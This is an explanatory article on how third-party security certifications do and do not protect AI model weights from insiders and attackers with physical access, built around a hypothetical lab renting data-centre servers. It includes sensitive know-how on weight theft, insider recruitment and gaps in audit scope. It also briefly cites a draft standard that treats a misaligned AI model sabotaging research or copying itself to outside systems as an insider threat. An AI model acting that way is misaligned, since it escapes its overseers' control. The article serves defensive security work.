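# Third-party certification of AI systems against insiders and attackers with physical access

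## What certification is, and what insiders and physical attackers can do

Security certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or site meets a stated standard. Buyers, regulators and courts use certificates because they can rarely take a device apart or inspect a supplier's building themselves. Much of today's practice descends from rules that the US Department of Defense began developing in the late 1960s for shared computers. Banks later relied on the successors of those rules for their card readers and key-storage devices. Owners of AI models now have a similar need, because a trained model is a set of files that often runs on machines in someone else's building, and some of the people who work there could copy it.

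In a hypothetical case, an AI laboratory has trained a model and rents servers in a data centre to run it for paying customers. A separate company, the operator, owns the servers, employs the technicians and rents the neighbouring racks to other firms. Before copying its model onto the servers, the laboratory wants to know whether anyone at the site could steal it. The laboratory cannot post a guard at every rack, so the operator offers certificates instead.

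### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the operator points to a certificate for the processor in its servers. A standards body wrote the requirements for the processor. The manufacturer, called the vendor, hired an assessor (a testing laboratory or auditor) to examine the processor and write a report. An accreditation body had already recognised the assessor as competent to do this work. A certification body read the report and issued the certificate. The AI laboratory is the relying party, which means it acts on the certificate without repeating the tests.

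Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, examined the financial incentives in two widely used certification schemes. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store and use secret keys. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for IT products ranging from smart cards to firewalls. Under both, the vendor selects and pays a commercial testing laboratory, and so has a reason to prefer a lenient one. To counter this, governments license the laboratories and can withdraw a licence, and a government body, not the laboratory, grants the certificate after reading the laboratory's report.

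In 2012, three security researchers at Cambridge doubted that the threat to withdraw a laboratory's licence had much force. They knew of no government that had ever done it, and strict laboratories complained of losing business. The researchers were well placed to know, but their account was not a survey. Still, the incentive to be lenient comes from who pays the laboratories, so it would exist even if every laboratory were honest.

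A party relying on a certificate may also know little about the tests behind it. In cases that Murdoch and his co-authors dealt with, banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence against customers who disputed a payment, but often withheld the certification report. Without the report, a court cannot see what the assessor left out. The AI laboratory's customers would be in much the same position, since they would depend on a certificate for a processor they neither bought nor chose.

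Accreditation, as used above, is official recognition that a certification body or an assessor, such as a testing laboratory, is competent. US government writers also use the word for approval to operate a system or facility. Directives from the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who used to head the US intelligence community, define it as management's official decision to permit an information system to operate in a specified environment at an acceptable level of risk.

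### What there is to steal, and where it sits

The AI laboratory's main concern is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why they deserve more attention than anything else in the system. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The weights are the result of expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The owner's usage limits and monitoring would not apply to the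 stolen copy.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so an owner has some chance of noticing a copy being sent out over a network. The architecture is far smaller, and RAND's team observed that an engineer can leave with it in their head. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers how to protect such know-how. Its central measure is compartmentalisation, which means each person sees only the part that their work requires.

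*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with two host processors, which run the operating system and manage the work, and eight accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The host reads the weights from disk into its own memory and sends them over a link called PCIe to the accelerators, each of which has its own memory. When several accelerators share one model, they are joined by a faster set of links called NVLink. A rented server usually also runs a hypervisor, the operator's program for dividing a machine among customers.

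A model's weights normally sit unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips. According to Asad and Grunseid, the hypervisor, the host operating system, another customer with sufficient privileges, or a person with physical access could read them there.

The remaining component is people. The AI laboratory's engineers hold passwords to the model, and the operator's technicians hold keys to the cabinets. Cleaners, guards and maintenance contractors pass through the building, and suppliers handled the equipment before it arrived.

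### What an insider can reach, and what a physical attacker can reach

A remote attacker starts from outside and has to find a flaw in an exposed program or trick someone into revealing a password, work through the network to the machine that holds the weights, and then get terabytes of data out past any traffic monitoring.

An insider skips most of those steps. The term covers anyone with authorised access who misuses it, willingly or under coercion, including the staff of the operator and of suppliers. An insider already has a working login, knows which alarms exist, and can do harm that looks like routine work. A US task force led by Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, described this threat in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), known as the Ware Report. An agent inside the organisation might commit sabotage that passes for an accident, take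 removable files, or plant a hidden way in for later use. An agent might also do nothing covert, and just learn how the installation runs and collect whatever information comes past.

According to RAND's team, recruiting insiders is easier than people tend to assume. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee without asking them to betray the company, by posing as someone else and fitting its story to the employee's convictions. For example, it could tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. It can also pay employees, threaten their relatives, or train candidates before the company advertises the job. Ana Montes, whose recruiters drew on her objections to US policy in Central America, spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how feasible many attacks are,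 but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A physical attacker can touch, open, probe or swap the hardware, for a minute or for a month, and may need no login at all. RAND's catalogue of known cases runs from the crude to the delicate:

- Burglars broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.
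- Thieves posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.
- Attackers can chill memory chips with liquid nitrogen so that the contents survive a restart, and then read out what remains, including encryption keys.

None of these depends on a flaw in the victim's software. Attackers can also tamper with a machine in advance. Ware's task force warned that a knowledgeable person could build a monitoring device into a computer during manufacture or major maintenance, and that maintenance staff could rewire a machine so that it bypassed its own protections while appearing to work normally. The task force therefore wanted physical protection to be continuous, even while the computer was switched off.

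In the invented case, the hardest person to defend against is the operator's technician, who is both an insider and a physical attacker. The technician has a badge, a reason to open the cabinet, and perhaps an administrator's account on the host. The AI laboratory did not hire the technician and cannot vet them.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Chip makers offer a partial defense called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. Using a TEE to protect data while it is being processed is called confidential computing. Isolating the computation does not by itself protect the inputs and outputs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda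 for the field, adds that a model needs narrow, controlled channels for input and output, and encryption of prompts and answers all the way to the customer.

On recent servers the protection extends from the host processor to the accelerators, with encryption on PCIe and NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when serving a model with everything configured well, by 30 to 40% with some poorly suited software settings, and by 10 to 13% in training. The low figure matters because an operator who loses a third of a machine's output will be tempted to leave the protection off.

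Sources disagree about whether the weights are safe inside the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, write that the weights stay encrypted in accelerator memory too. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to scramble the layout of that memory, argues that someone who probes the hardware or bypasses its firmware can still recover readable weights from it, even with confidential computing switched on. Both papers promote a remedy. But Asad and Grunseid state that they tested speed and took the security as given, so their claim about accelerator memory is an assumption of the study, not a result. The AI laboratory would do better to plan as though someone with the right tools could read that memory.

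A distant customer needs to verify that a TEE is there before relying on it. Remote attestation makes this possible through a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the exchange. The AI laboratory sends a nonce, a number it has never used before. The processor computes a measurement, which is a digital fingerprint of the TEE's initial code and configuration, and signs it together with the nonce. The laboratory then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the software it approved, and that the nonce is the one it just sent, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. If all three checks pass, the laboratory can send its weights.

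This evidence is strong but narrow. It depends on the manufacturer, who in effect vouches for its own chip without an independent assessor. The fingerprint describes the software only at launch. None of the three checks covers the chip's physical surroundings, so a genuine chip running approved software will pass whether it is in a locked cage or on a thief's workbench.

### Design, installation and recertification

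Ware's task force had already distinguished the security of the computer from the security of the room that housed it. The Department of Defense was buying computers that served many users at once, often from distant terminals, and needed to decide which could hold classified information. The task force defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating how effective a system's security controls are, and divided the work into three kinds.

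Design certification uses tests and inspections to establish that the safeguards designed into the hardware and software work as intended and that together they are good enough. The task force wanted this done by a team independent of the designers, the maintainers and the agency that would use the system. That team also had to write the procedures for the later checks.

Installation certification covers the product as installed and run. Following the procedures from the design stage, inspectors confirm that the hardware, software and procedural safeguards are present and working in the equipment and on its communication links. They must also examine how the organisation works, who controls the equipment, and whether the physical safeguards are appropriate. In the rented data centre, this would mean checking that the operator has switched on confidential computing in these particular servers,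 that the cabinets lock, and that someone knows who holds the keys.

Recertification repeats some of this later. The task force called for it periodically, after a malfunction, and after any maintenance or modification, scheduled or not. It recommended no fixed interval and left the depth of each check to the local security officer, who could ask for expert advice. Under this rule, replacing a failed accelerator in the AI laboratory's server would call for recertification.

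Murdoch and his co-authors applied this division to the modern schemes and found that FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, like the US military criteria that preceded them, are design certification only. Such a certificate can establish that a product is able to provide some protection, but they argued that without installation certification it is difficult to claim that a working system does provide it. The edition of FIPS 140 issued since then, FIPS 140-3, still covers a module and not the building that houses it. The certificate which the operator showed the AI laboratory is also a design certificate, and would be equally valid whether the processor was in a bank vault or an unlocked cupboard.

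In the payments industry, Visa and MasterCard run their own schemes that come close to installation certification and include some of the tests Ware's task force had in mind. The card companies do not publish the procedures or the results. This secrecy would have mattered less in 1970, because the task force assumed that a single agency owned the system, ran it and answered for its secrets. In a rented data centre, the AI laboratory owns the weights, the operator owns the machines and the vendor paid for the tests, so an inspection report that only one of them can see is of little use to the others.

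## Stating what is protected, from whom, and within what boundary

Before an assessor can test the rented servers, someone has to write down what the AI laboratory wants to protect, which attackers the protection must stop, and which machines, rooms and people the assessor will examine. Without this description, the assessor would have to test whether the servers are "secure" in general, which is impossible. The assessor will not look at anything outside the description. The vendor of the operator's processor will already have written one for buyers in general, so the laboratory needs to know whether it fits this data centre.

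### Assets, and three ways to lose them

An asset is anything its owner values and wants to protect. It loses its confidentiality when someone reads or copies it without permission, its integrity when someone alters it, and its availability when the people entitled to use it cannot. The laboratory has four kinds of asset to consider:

- Model weights. A thief would copy them, and a saboteur would change them so that the model gave wrong or harmful answers.
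- Keys. Suppose the laboratory sends its weights in encrypted form and releases the key only to a server that passes remote attestation. Anyone who obtains the key can then read any copy of the file.
- User data, meaning customers' prompts and the model's answers. Customers expect privacy, and a rival who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them.
- Training code and research notes. The servers do not need these to answer customers, so the laboratory can protect them by keeping them off the machines.

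*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list and is meant to protect all three properties. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together engineers from AI laboratories, data-centre companies and government. RAND's 2024 report on model weights covered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, and left integrity and availability to others. A site could therefore do well by RAND's measures and still have weak defences against a technician who corrupts the model.

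The properties also differ in how well an owner can recover from losing them. If someone alters the weights and the laboratory notices, it can reload a clean copy, but it cannot undo a theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. For the rented servers, the laboratory decides to claim confidentiality for the weights, keys and user data, and integrity for the weights. It leaves availability to the service contract because a certified chip cannot stop someone who can open a cabinet from unplugging a server.

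The claim also has to identify which copy of the weights it covers. RAND's team considered five settings: training, research, the laboratory's own use, a public service, and a customer running the model on its own premises. They listed extra, less secure copies among the ways an attacker could reach the weights. Certifying rented servers would give no assurance about a second copy on a researcher's machine.

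### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers' operations into five classes by the people, time, money and access behind them. Each RAND security level (RAND SL) is the protection needed against the class with the same number. A class's budget is the upper limit for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL1 | Amateur | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
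| RAND SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
| RAND SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
| RAND SL4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
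| RAND SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest powers | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year, while only a handful fall into the fifth class. The dollar figures understate what a state can do, because it can reuse an existing way of breaking into a common program at little extra cost.

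RAND built the scale by listing 38 ways to steal weights. It asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker, and generally placed the defence at the lowest level where the rating rose above 1. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but their answers varied widely on break-ins, supply chains and recruited employees, and on what the strongest attackers could do. The scale is therefore least certain for some of the attackers that matter most in a shared data centre.

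RAND's wording reflects some of this uncertainty. A system at RAND SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its own.

RAND's scale includes insiders only from RAND SL3 up, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at RAND SL2. RAND SL3 groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. The operator's technician fits this class awkwardly, because RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the laboratory's own research team and the technician works for a supplier. A claim meant to cover the technician should therefore mention the technician explicitly.

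A security level also has to apply to a specific asset. RAND has since defined a parallel set of levels for algorithmic know-how, and a laboratory might reasonably aim for level four for its model weights and level two for its know-how.

An assessor could not certify a site to "RAND SL3" from the 2024 report alone, because RAND did not present its lists of measures as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Later documents are closer to what an assessor could use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 specific controls, and the SL5 Task Force wrote its draft as additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls.

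Thiergart and colleagues use RAND's description of its strongest attacker almost unchanged: about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. They expect such an attacker to use insiders, the supply chain, physical intrusion, network attacks, inputs crafted to compromise the model, and side channels, which are unintended signals such as a chip's power use or radio emissions. Their draft is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for that research than for sale to customers. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as an insider. The draft contains no measures specific to that threat, though many of the defences against states would also help.

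### Security targets and protection profiles

The Common Criteria has a fixed form for claims about products. The vendor writes a security target, which describes one product and what it should withstand. Buyers or technical committees can write a protection profile, which does the same for a type of product without assuming a specific design. A vendor can then declare that its security target conforms to the profile, so buyers can compare rival products on the same terms.

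atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, outlines the parts of a security target in order. The vendor identifies and describes the product, and lists any profiles it follows. Next comes the security problem, made up of threats, policies that the owner or the law imposes, and assumptions. The vendor then sets objectives that would solve the problem, and finally turns them into detailed requirements.

The vendor also decides what is evaluated. Under Common Criteria (2022), this "target of evaluation" can be a whole product, a combination of products, or a single part, such as a chip's encryption circuit. Everything else, including the rest of the same product, belongs to the operational environment. The rules forbid presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

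The boundary depends on settings as well as components. A product with many options may meet its requirements in only a few combinations, and the evaluation applies only to those. If a vendor had its processor evaluated with confidential computing switched on, the certificate does not cover a server whose operator has switched it off to regain speed.

Each threat consists of an agent, a harmful action and an asset. The writer can add the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motive. For the rented servers, one threat might read: "A technician employed by the operator, with a cabinet key and an administrator's account, copies the model weights from host memory."

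The writer then must trace every threat to at least one objective, and every objective back to a threat, policy or assumption. An objective can apply to the product ("the processor shall keep the weights encrypted in memory") or to the environment ("the operator shall admit only authorised staff to the cabinets"). The writer translates the product's objectives into a standard technical language so that the assessor knows exactly what to test. Objectives for the environment stay in ordinary prose because nobody will test them.

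The writer also chooses how thoroughly the assessor should examine the product, and this choice should match the threats. In Common Criteria's example of a mismatch, the threats include a very capable attacker, but the assessor does little or no analysis of the product's weaknesses.

An evaluation of this kind supports the claim that the product and its environment together counter the listed threats if the product meets its requirements and the environment meets its objectives. The assessor examines the first condition and assumes the second.

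### How an assumption removes a threat

If the vendor expects trouble meeting the technician threat, it could add the assumption "Administrators of the host are trustworthy" to the security target. The matching objective for the environment would be that the operator employs only honest administrators. Because the technician has an administrator's account, the threat no longer arises under this assumption. The tracing is complete, and the assessor has nothing to test on this point. The processor can therefore earn its certificate even though the technician can still copy the weights.

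Published profiles contain similar assumptions. ND-iTC (2025), a committee that writes the Common Criteria profile for network devices such as firewalls, assumes that the device's surroundings protect it physically, so the profile has no requirements for tamper protection or any other defence against physical attack. ND-iTC also assumes that administrators are trusted and lack malicious intent, and it does not expect the device to withstand an administrator who actively works to defeat its security. Version 4.0, from November 2025, turns both assumptions into objectives for the device's environment. One calls for physical security "commensurate with the value" of the device and its data, and the buyer must work out what that means.

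The same profile covers virtual network devices, which are programs running on shared hardware. For these, ND-iTC assumes that the hardware is in a protected place, that the hypervisor's administrator is honest, and that the hypervisor keeps its customers apart. If the laboratory put such a virtual firewall in front of its model, it would be relying on these assumptions about the operator's building, staff and software, and the firewall's certificate, though valid, would offer no evidence for any of them.

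There are reasonable arguments for this approach. Evaluation takes time and money, and a device built for a locked room may not need an expensive tamper-proof case. Other assessors may already have examined parts of the surroundings. Readers can also see the assumptions, and an evaluator must check the security target itself, which can expose assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product. Profile writers typically expect administrators to follow the rules at all times, but the level of trust varies, according to a note to the Common Criteria definition of an administrator.

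Nobody in the process has to check whether an assumption is true of a particular buyer. The evaluators take the choice of threats and assumptions as given. ND-iTC describes its members as coming from certification bodies, laboratories and vendors, and does not mention buyers. In one example from Common Criteria, the environment must ensure that administrative staff do not behave maliciously, so the buyer writes penalties into the staff's contracts. A company can do that with its own employees, but the laboratory has no contract with the operator's technician. A penalty clause also would not deter someone whom a foreign intelligence service has threatened or paid.

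A buyer can find most of this quickly in two parts of the security target, the assumptions and the objectives for the operational environment. Each entry there describes a job for someone other than the vendor. If the laboratory cannot say who at the data centre does that job and who has checked that it is done, the threat that job is meant to counter is still unaddressed.

### Three claims for the rented servers

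The laboratory can now write its own claims, each of which also covers the attackers in the claim before it.

- Remote attacker only. Someone who can reach the servers only through a network, with the skill and budget of RAND's second class, cannot obtain readable weights, keys or user data, or alter the weights.
- Dishonest data-centre technician. The same holds against one technician employed by the operator, who has a cabinet key and an administrator's account on the host, and who works alone during maintenance visits with equipment one person can carry.
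- State-backed team with a recruited insider. The same holds against a team of RAND's fourth class that has recruited one employee of either the operator or the laboratory.

The table shows what each claim requires of each part of the system. "Inside" means the part is within the certified boundary and an assessor examines it. "Assumed" means the claim depends on the part but nobody checks it. "Hostile" means the claim must hold even if the attacker controls the part.

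| Part of the system | Remote attacker | Technician | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that answers customers | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Laboratory's attestation checks and key release | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Inside | Hostile | Hostile |
| Processors, accelerators and the links between them | Assumed | Inside | Inside |
| Cabinets, cameras and maintenance procedures | Assumed | Inside | Inside |
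| Operator's staff | Assumed | One person hostile | One person may be hostile |
| Laboratory's staff | Assumed | Assumed | One person may be hostile |
| Chip makers, suppliers and deliveries | Assumed | Assumed | Inside |

The claim about remote attackers depends on the same assumptions as the network-device profile, that the building is protected and the administrators are honest, so ordinary product certificates can support much of it. The laboratory does not need a trusted execution environment if it trusts the operator and the assessor finds the hypervisor sound.

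When the attacker is a technician with an administrator's account, the hypervisor no longer counts as a defence, because the attacker can control it. The laboratory has to rely on the hardware to keep the hypervisor out, which brings the chips and their links inside the boundary. It also has to reject any certificate that depends on trusted administrators or a protected room.

That second condition is hard to meet because commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. The room therefore needs locks, cameras and rules about who may open a cabinet. The chip's certificate does not cover the room, so the laboratory will need a different kind of assessor for it. The laboratory must also read the operator's rules closely. Operators commonly require an administrator to accompany maintenance workers near the equipment, but this does not prevent theft by the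 administrator.

Without the limits on the technician's time and tools, the assessor would not know whether to test against someone with a screwdriver for twenty minutes or someone with a laboratory bench for a month. The claim as written does not cover a technician who takes a server home, so the laboratory would need either a stronger claim or a reliable way to notice a missing server.

If the attacker is the state-backed team, the boundary has to include the laboratory itself. The laboratory's engineers can approve software that the servers will accept as genuine, so one recruited engineer could get a program that leaks the weights past every attestation check. An assessor would have to examine how the laboratory vets its staff and whether one person can approve a release alone. The team could also tamper with a server before delivery, so the boundary has to include the supply chain too.

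Even this claim depends on assumptions that the laboratory should write down. It assumes that the attacker has recruited only one insider, since two working together could defeat a rule that requires two approvals. It also assumes that the attacking state is foreign. RAND warned that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for domestic operations, since such a service may not need to break in. If the data centre is in such a country, the laboratory should state whether the claim covers attacks by the local government.

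The laboratory could not extend the claim to RAND's fifth class of attacker without changing its business. Thiergart and colleagues' design for that attacker is a network with no outside connections, meant for developing, training and internally using models. Serving paying customers over the internet does not fit that design, nor does using a building where the operator rents neighboring racks to others.

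## Choosing a certification scheme and an assessor

Once the AI laboratory has written its claims, it can check whether the operator's certificates support any of them. Suppose the operator sends a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the device that stores its keys, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the company, and a SOC 2 report on its hosting service. A different kind of assessor produced each document and examined different things. If none of the documents is relevant to the claims, someone will have to choose another scheme and hire another assessor.

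### What assessors examine under each scheme

FIPS 140-3 and the Common Criteria are schemes for products, under which testing laboratories examine a device and sometimes attack it. Since February 2025 the EU has had its own version of the Common Criteria, EUCC, which keeps the method and replaces the separate national schemes in EU countries. The other schemes the AI laboratory is likely to meet cover organisations and services.

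American business customers routinely ask for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Licensed independent accountants use them to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026).

The organisation first describes its system and the controls it operates, for example "a manager approves every request for a cabinet key". For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether staff carried them out over a period, usually three to twelve months. The accountant might pick thirty key requests from that period and ask to see the approval for each. Because organisations write their own controls, two companies with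 clean SOC 2 reports may protect their cabinets very differently. The AICPA is taking comments on a new edition of the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The organisation decides which sites and services to include, assesses its own risks, and picks measures to reduce them. An annex lists 93 possible measures, 14 of them physical, and the organisation may omit any if it can justify doing so. Auditors from a certification body read the documents and then visit, looking for evidence that the organisation follows this process properly and corrects the faults it finds. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to developing and using AI responsibly, not to protecting servers.

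FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor checks the service against a selection of controls from the government's main security catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues extended for their SL5 draft. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service. This authorisation is accreditation in the US government's sense of approval to operate.

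The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs STAR, a public registry of providers' security, and has added a section for AI. An AI provider can publish its own answers to a questionnaire (Level 1) or obtain an outside assessment (Level 2).

In the table, "tested" means that an assessor attacks the product as an insider or an attacker with physical access might. "Reviewed" means that an assessor checks whether protective measures exist and whether staff follow them, without attacking anything.

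| Scheme | Object | Who issues the result | How long it lasts | Insiders | Physical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | A joint US and Canadian government programme | Normally five years | Mostly assumed honest once they have logged in | Tested, from hardly at all at Level 1 to heavily at Level 4 |
| Common Criteria | An IT product or part of one | A national certification body | Normally five years | Depends on the security target; administrators usually assumed honest | Depends on the security target; tested for smart cards, assumed away for many network devices |
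| EUCC | As for Common Criteria | A certification body in an EU country | Normally up to five years | As for Common Criteria | As for Common Criteria |
| SOC 2 Type II | A service organisation's controls over a past period | The accounting firm that did the work | No expiry date, but buyers usually want a new report each year | Reviewed by sample | Reviewed, if the site is in scope |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's way of managing information security | An accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Reviewed | Reviewed, if the site is in scope |
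| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's way of managing AI | An accredited certification body | Three years, with yearly visits | Largely ignored | Ignored |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service for US agencies | A federal agency, using an independent assessor's findings | While monitoring and yearly assessments continue | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| STAR for AI | An AI provider's controls | The provider at Level 1; an outside body at Level 2 | One year at Level 1; longer at Level 2 | Provider's own answers at Level 1; depth varies above it | Provider's own answers at Level 1; depth varies above it |

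An assessor following any of these schemes could complete the assessment without testing what the operator's technician can do. Testing laboratories attack some products physically, but they usually assume that whoever administers the product is honest. Accountants and ISO auditors check that the operator screened its technicians and that a manager signed for each key, but they do not give someone a badge and a key and see whether that person can leave with the weights.

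Under SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation also sets the scope of its own assessment. An operator could hold a valid ISO certificate that covers its head office and software team but not its server hall. An operator that rents its building can exclude the landlord's guards and locks from its SOC 2 report, a practice accountants call carving out a supplier.

A later audit can inherit these gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors of AI companies to collect existing SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports where they are available. The auditors should then confirm that the earlier assessors covered the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, and that the company fixed the faults those assessors found. But if no earlier assessor visited the data hall, their reports give the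 new auditor no evidence about it.

Leading AI companies also rely on ISO and SOC 2 results, which they publish on web pages called trust centres, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) noted in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They saw little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or whether a company keeps to its own safety framework. They also pointed out that evaluating a model's behaviour, which is what most outside AI assessors do, does not protect its weights from theft. To assess that protection, an auditor has to examine the systems around the model, including access controls, logging and storage.

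### AI Assurance Levels

Two assessors can examine the same site under the same scheme with very different degrees of care. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale for this, four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that rate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company justifies. RAND's levels instead rate the strongest attacker that a defence should withstand. Because the two scales measure different things, an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's security is poor.

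At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one AI system, querying several versions of the model through an interface, reading a limited set of internal documents and interviewing key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor could report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor relies on the company's own statements for much else, and would not expect to notice intentional concealment.

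An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months. The auditor sees some of the model's internals, reads training logs and records of decisions, and interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. This can reveal sloppiness, basic failures of security controls, and places where staff do not follow the written policy. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so the audit would probably miss a hidden system or long-running concealment.

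At AAL-3 (high assurance), a lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring continues between visits. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs if the company's computing power is properly accounted for. The auditors would still miss deception that compromised the monitoring tools, collusion among several parties, or hardware altered before delivery.

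AAL-4 (very high assurance) draws on methods for verifying arms-control treaties. Several independently selected teams would inspect buildings at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and test the monitoring system by attacking it. They would offer rewards to whistleblowers who disclose theft or unreported computing power. Their conclusions are meant to hold even if the company has ample resources and uses every opportunity to cheat.

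A company that set out to deceive its auditors would therefore probably get past AAL-1 and AAL-2. AAL-3 should catch most such companies, although Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception that matters.

No one can yet buy an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged neither technically or organisationally feasible, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. One obstacle is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its chips so that an undeclared training run would show up as missing time. They call this technically challenging. Auditors would also need tamper-evident records of how the company trained each model, and a way to examine secrets without leaking them. OpenMined,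 a non-profit, has tested software for evaluations that protect both sides' secrets with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using trusted execution environments on Nvidia accelerators, but only on small systems that were not in production. Staff are also scarce, as Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in this kind of safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff.

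They give rough cost estimates, with "very high uncertainty", of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI companies, such as METR and the AI Underwriting Company, and would gain from more demand for audits, so their advice on how much auditing a company should buy calls for caution. This interest does not weaken their account of what each level would miss, because that account counts against the audits now on sale.

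The AI laboratory cannot apply the scale directly to the data centre, because Brundage and colleagues designed it for companies that develop AI. The laboratory can still use it to judge how much physical evidence an audit includes. Inspections of buildings and tests of hardware for tampering appear only at AAL-4, so if another company's model had passed an AAL-2 audit, that company's customers would know little about who could open the cabinets.

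### Who pays the assessor

The operator chose and paid the assessors behind every document it sent. Murdoch and his co-authors found the same conflict in product testing, but there a government body at least reads the test report before issuing a certificate. In SOC 2, the accounting firm that the client hired writes and issues the opinion, and no separate body reads it first. ISO certification bodies also issue certificates to the clients who pay them, but national accreditation bodies check samples of their work.

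Even if payment does not depend on the result, an assessor may expect future contracts, or continued access to a company's models, to depend on favourable findings, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They fear that AI auditing could decline into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

The clearest evidence that payment affects auditors' honesty comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely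 than those under the usual rules to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Repeating a measurement of smoke is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether a data centre's staff follow procedure.

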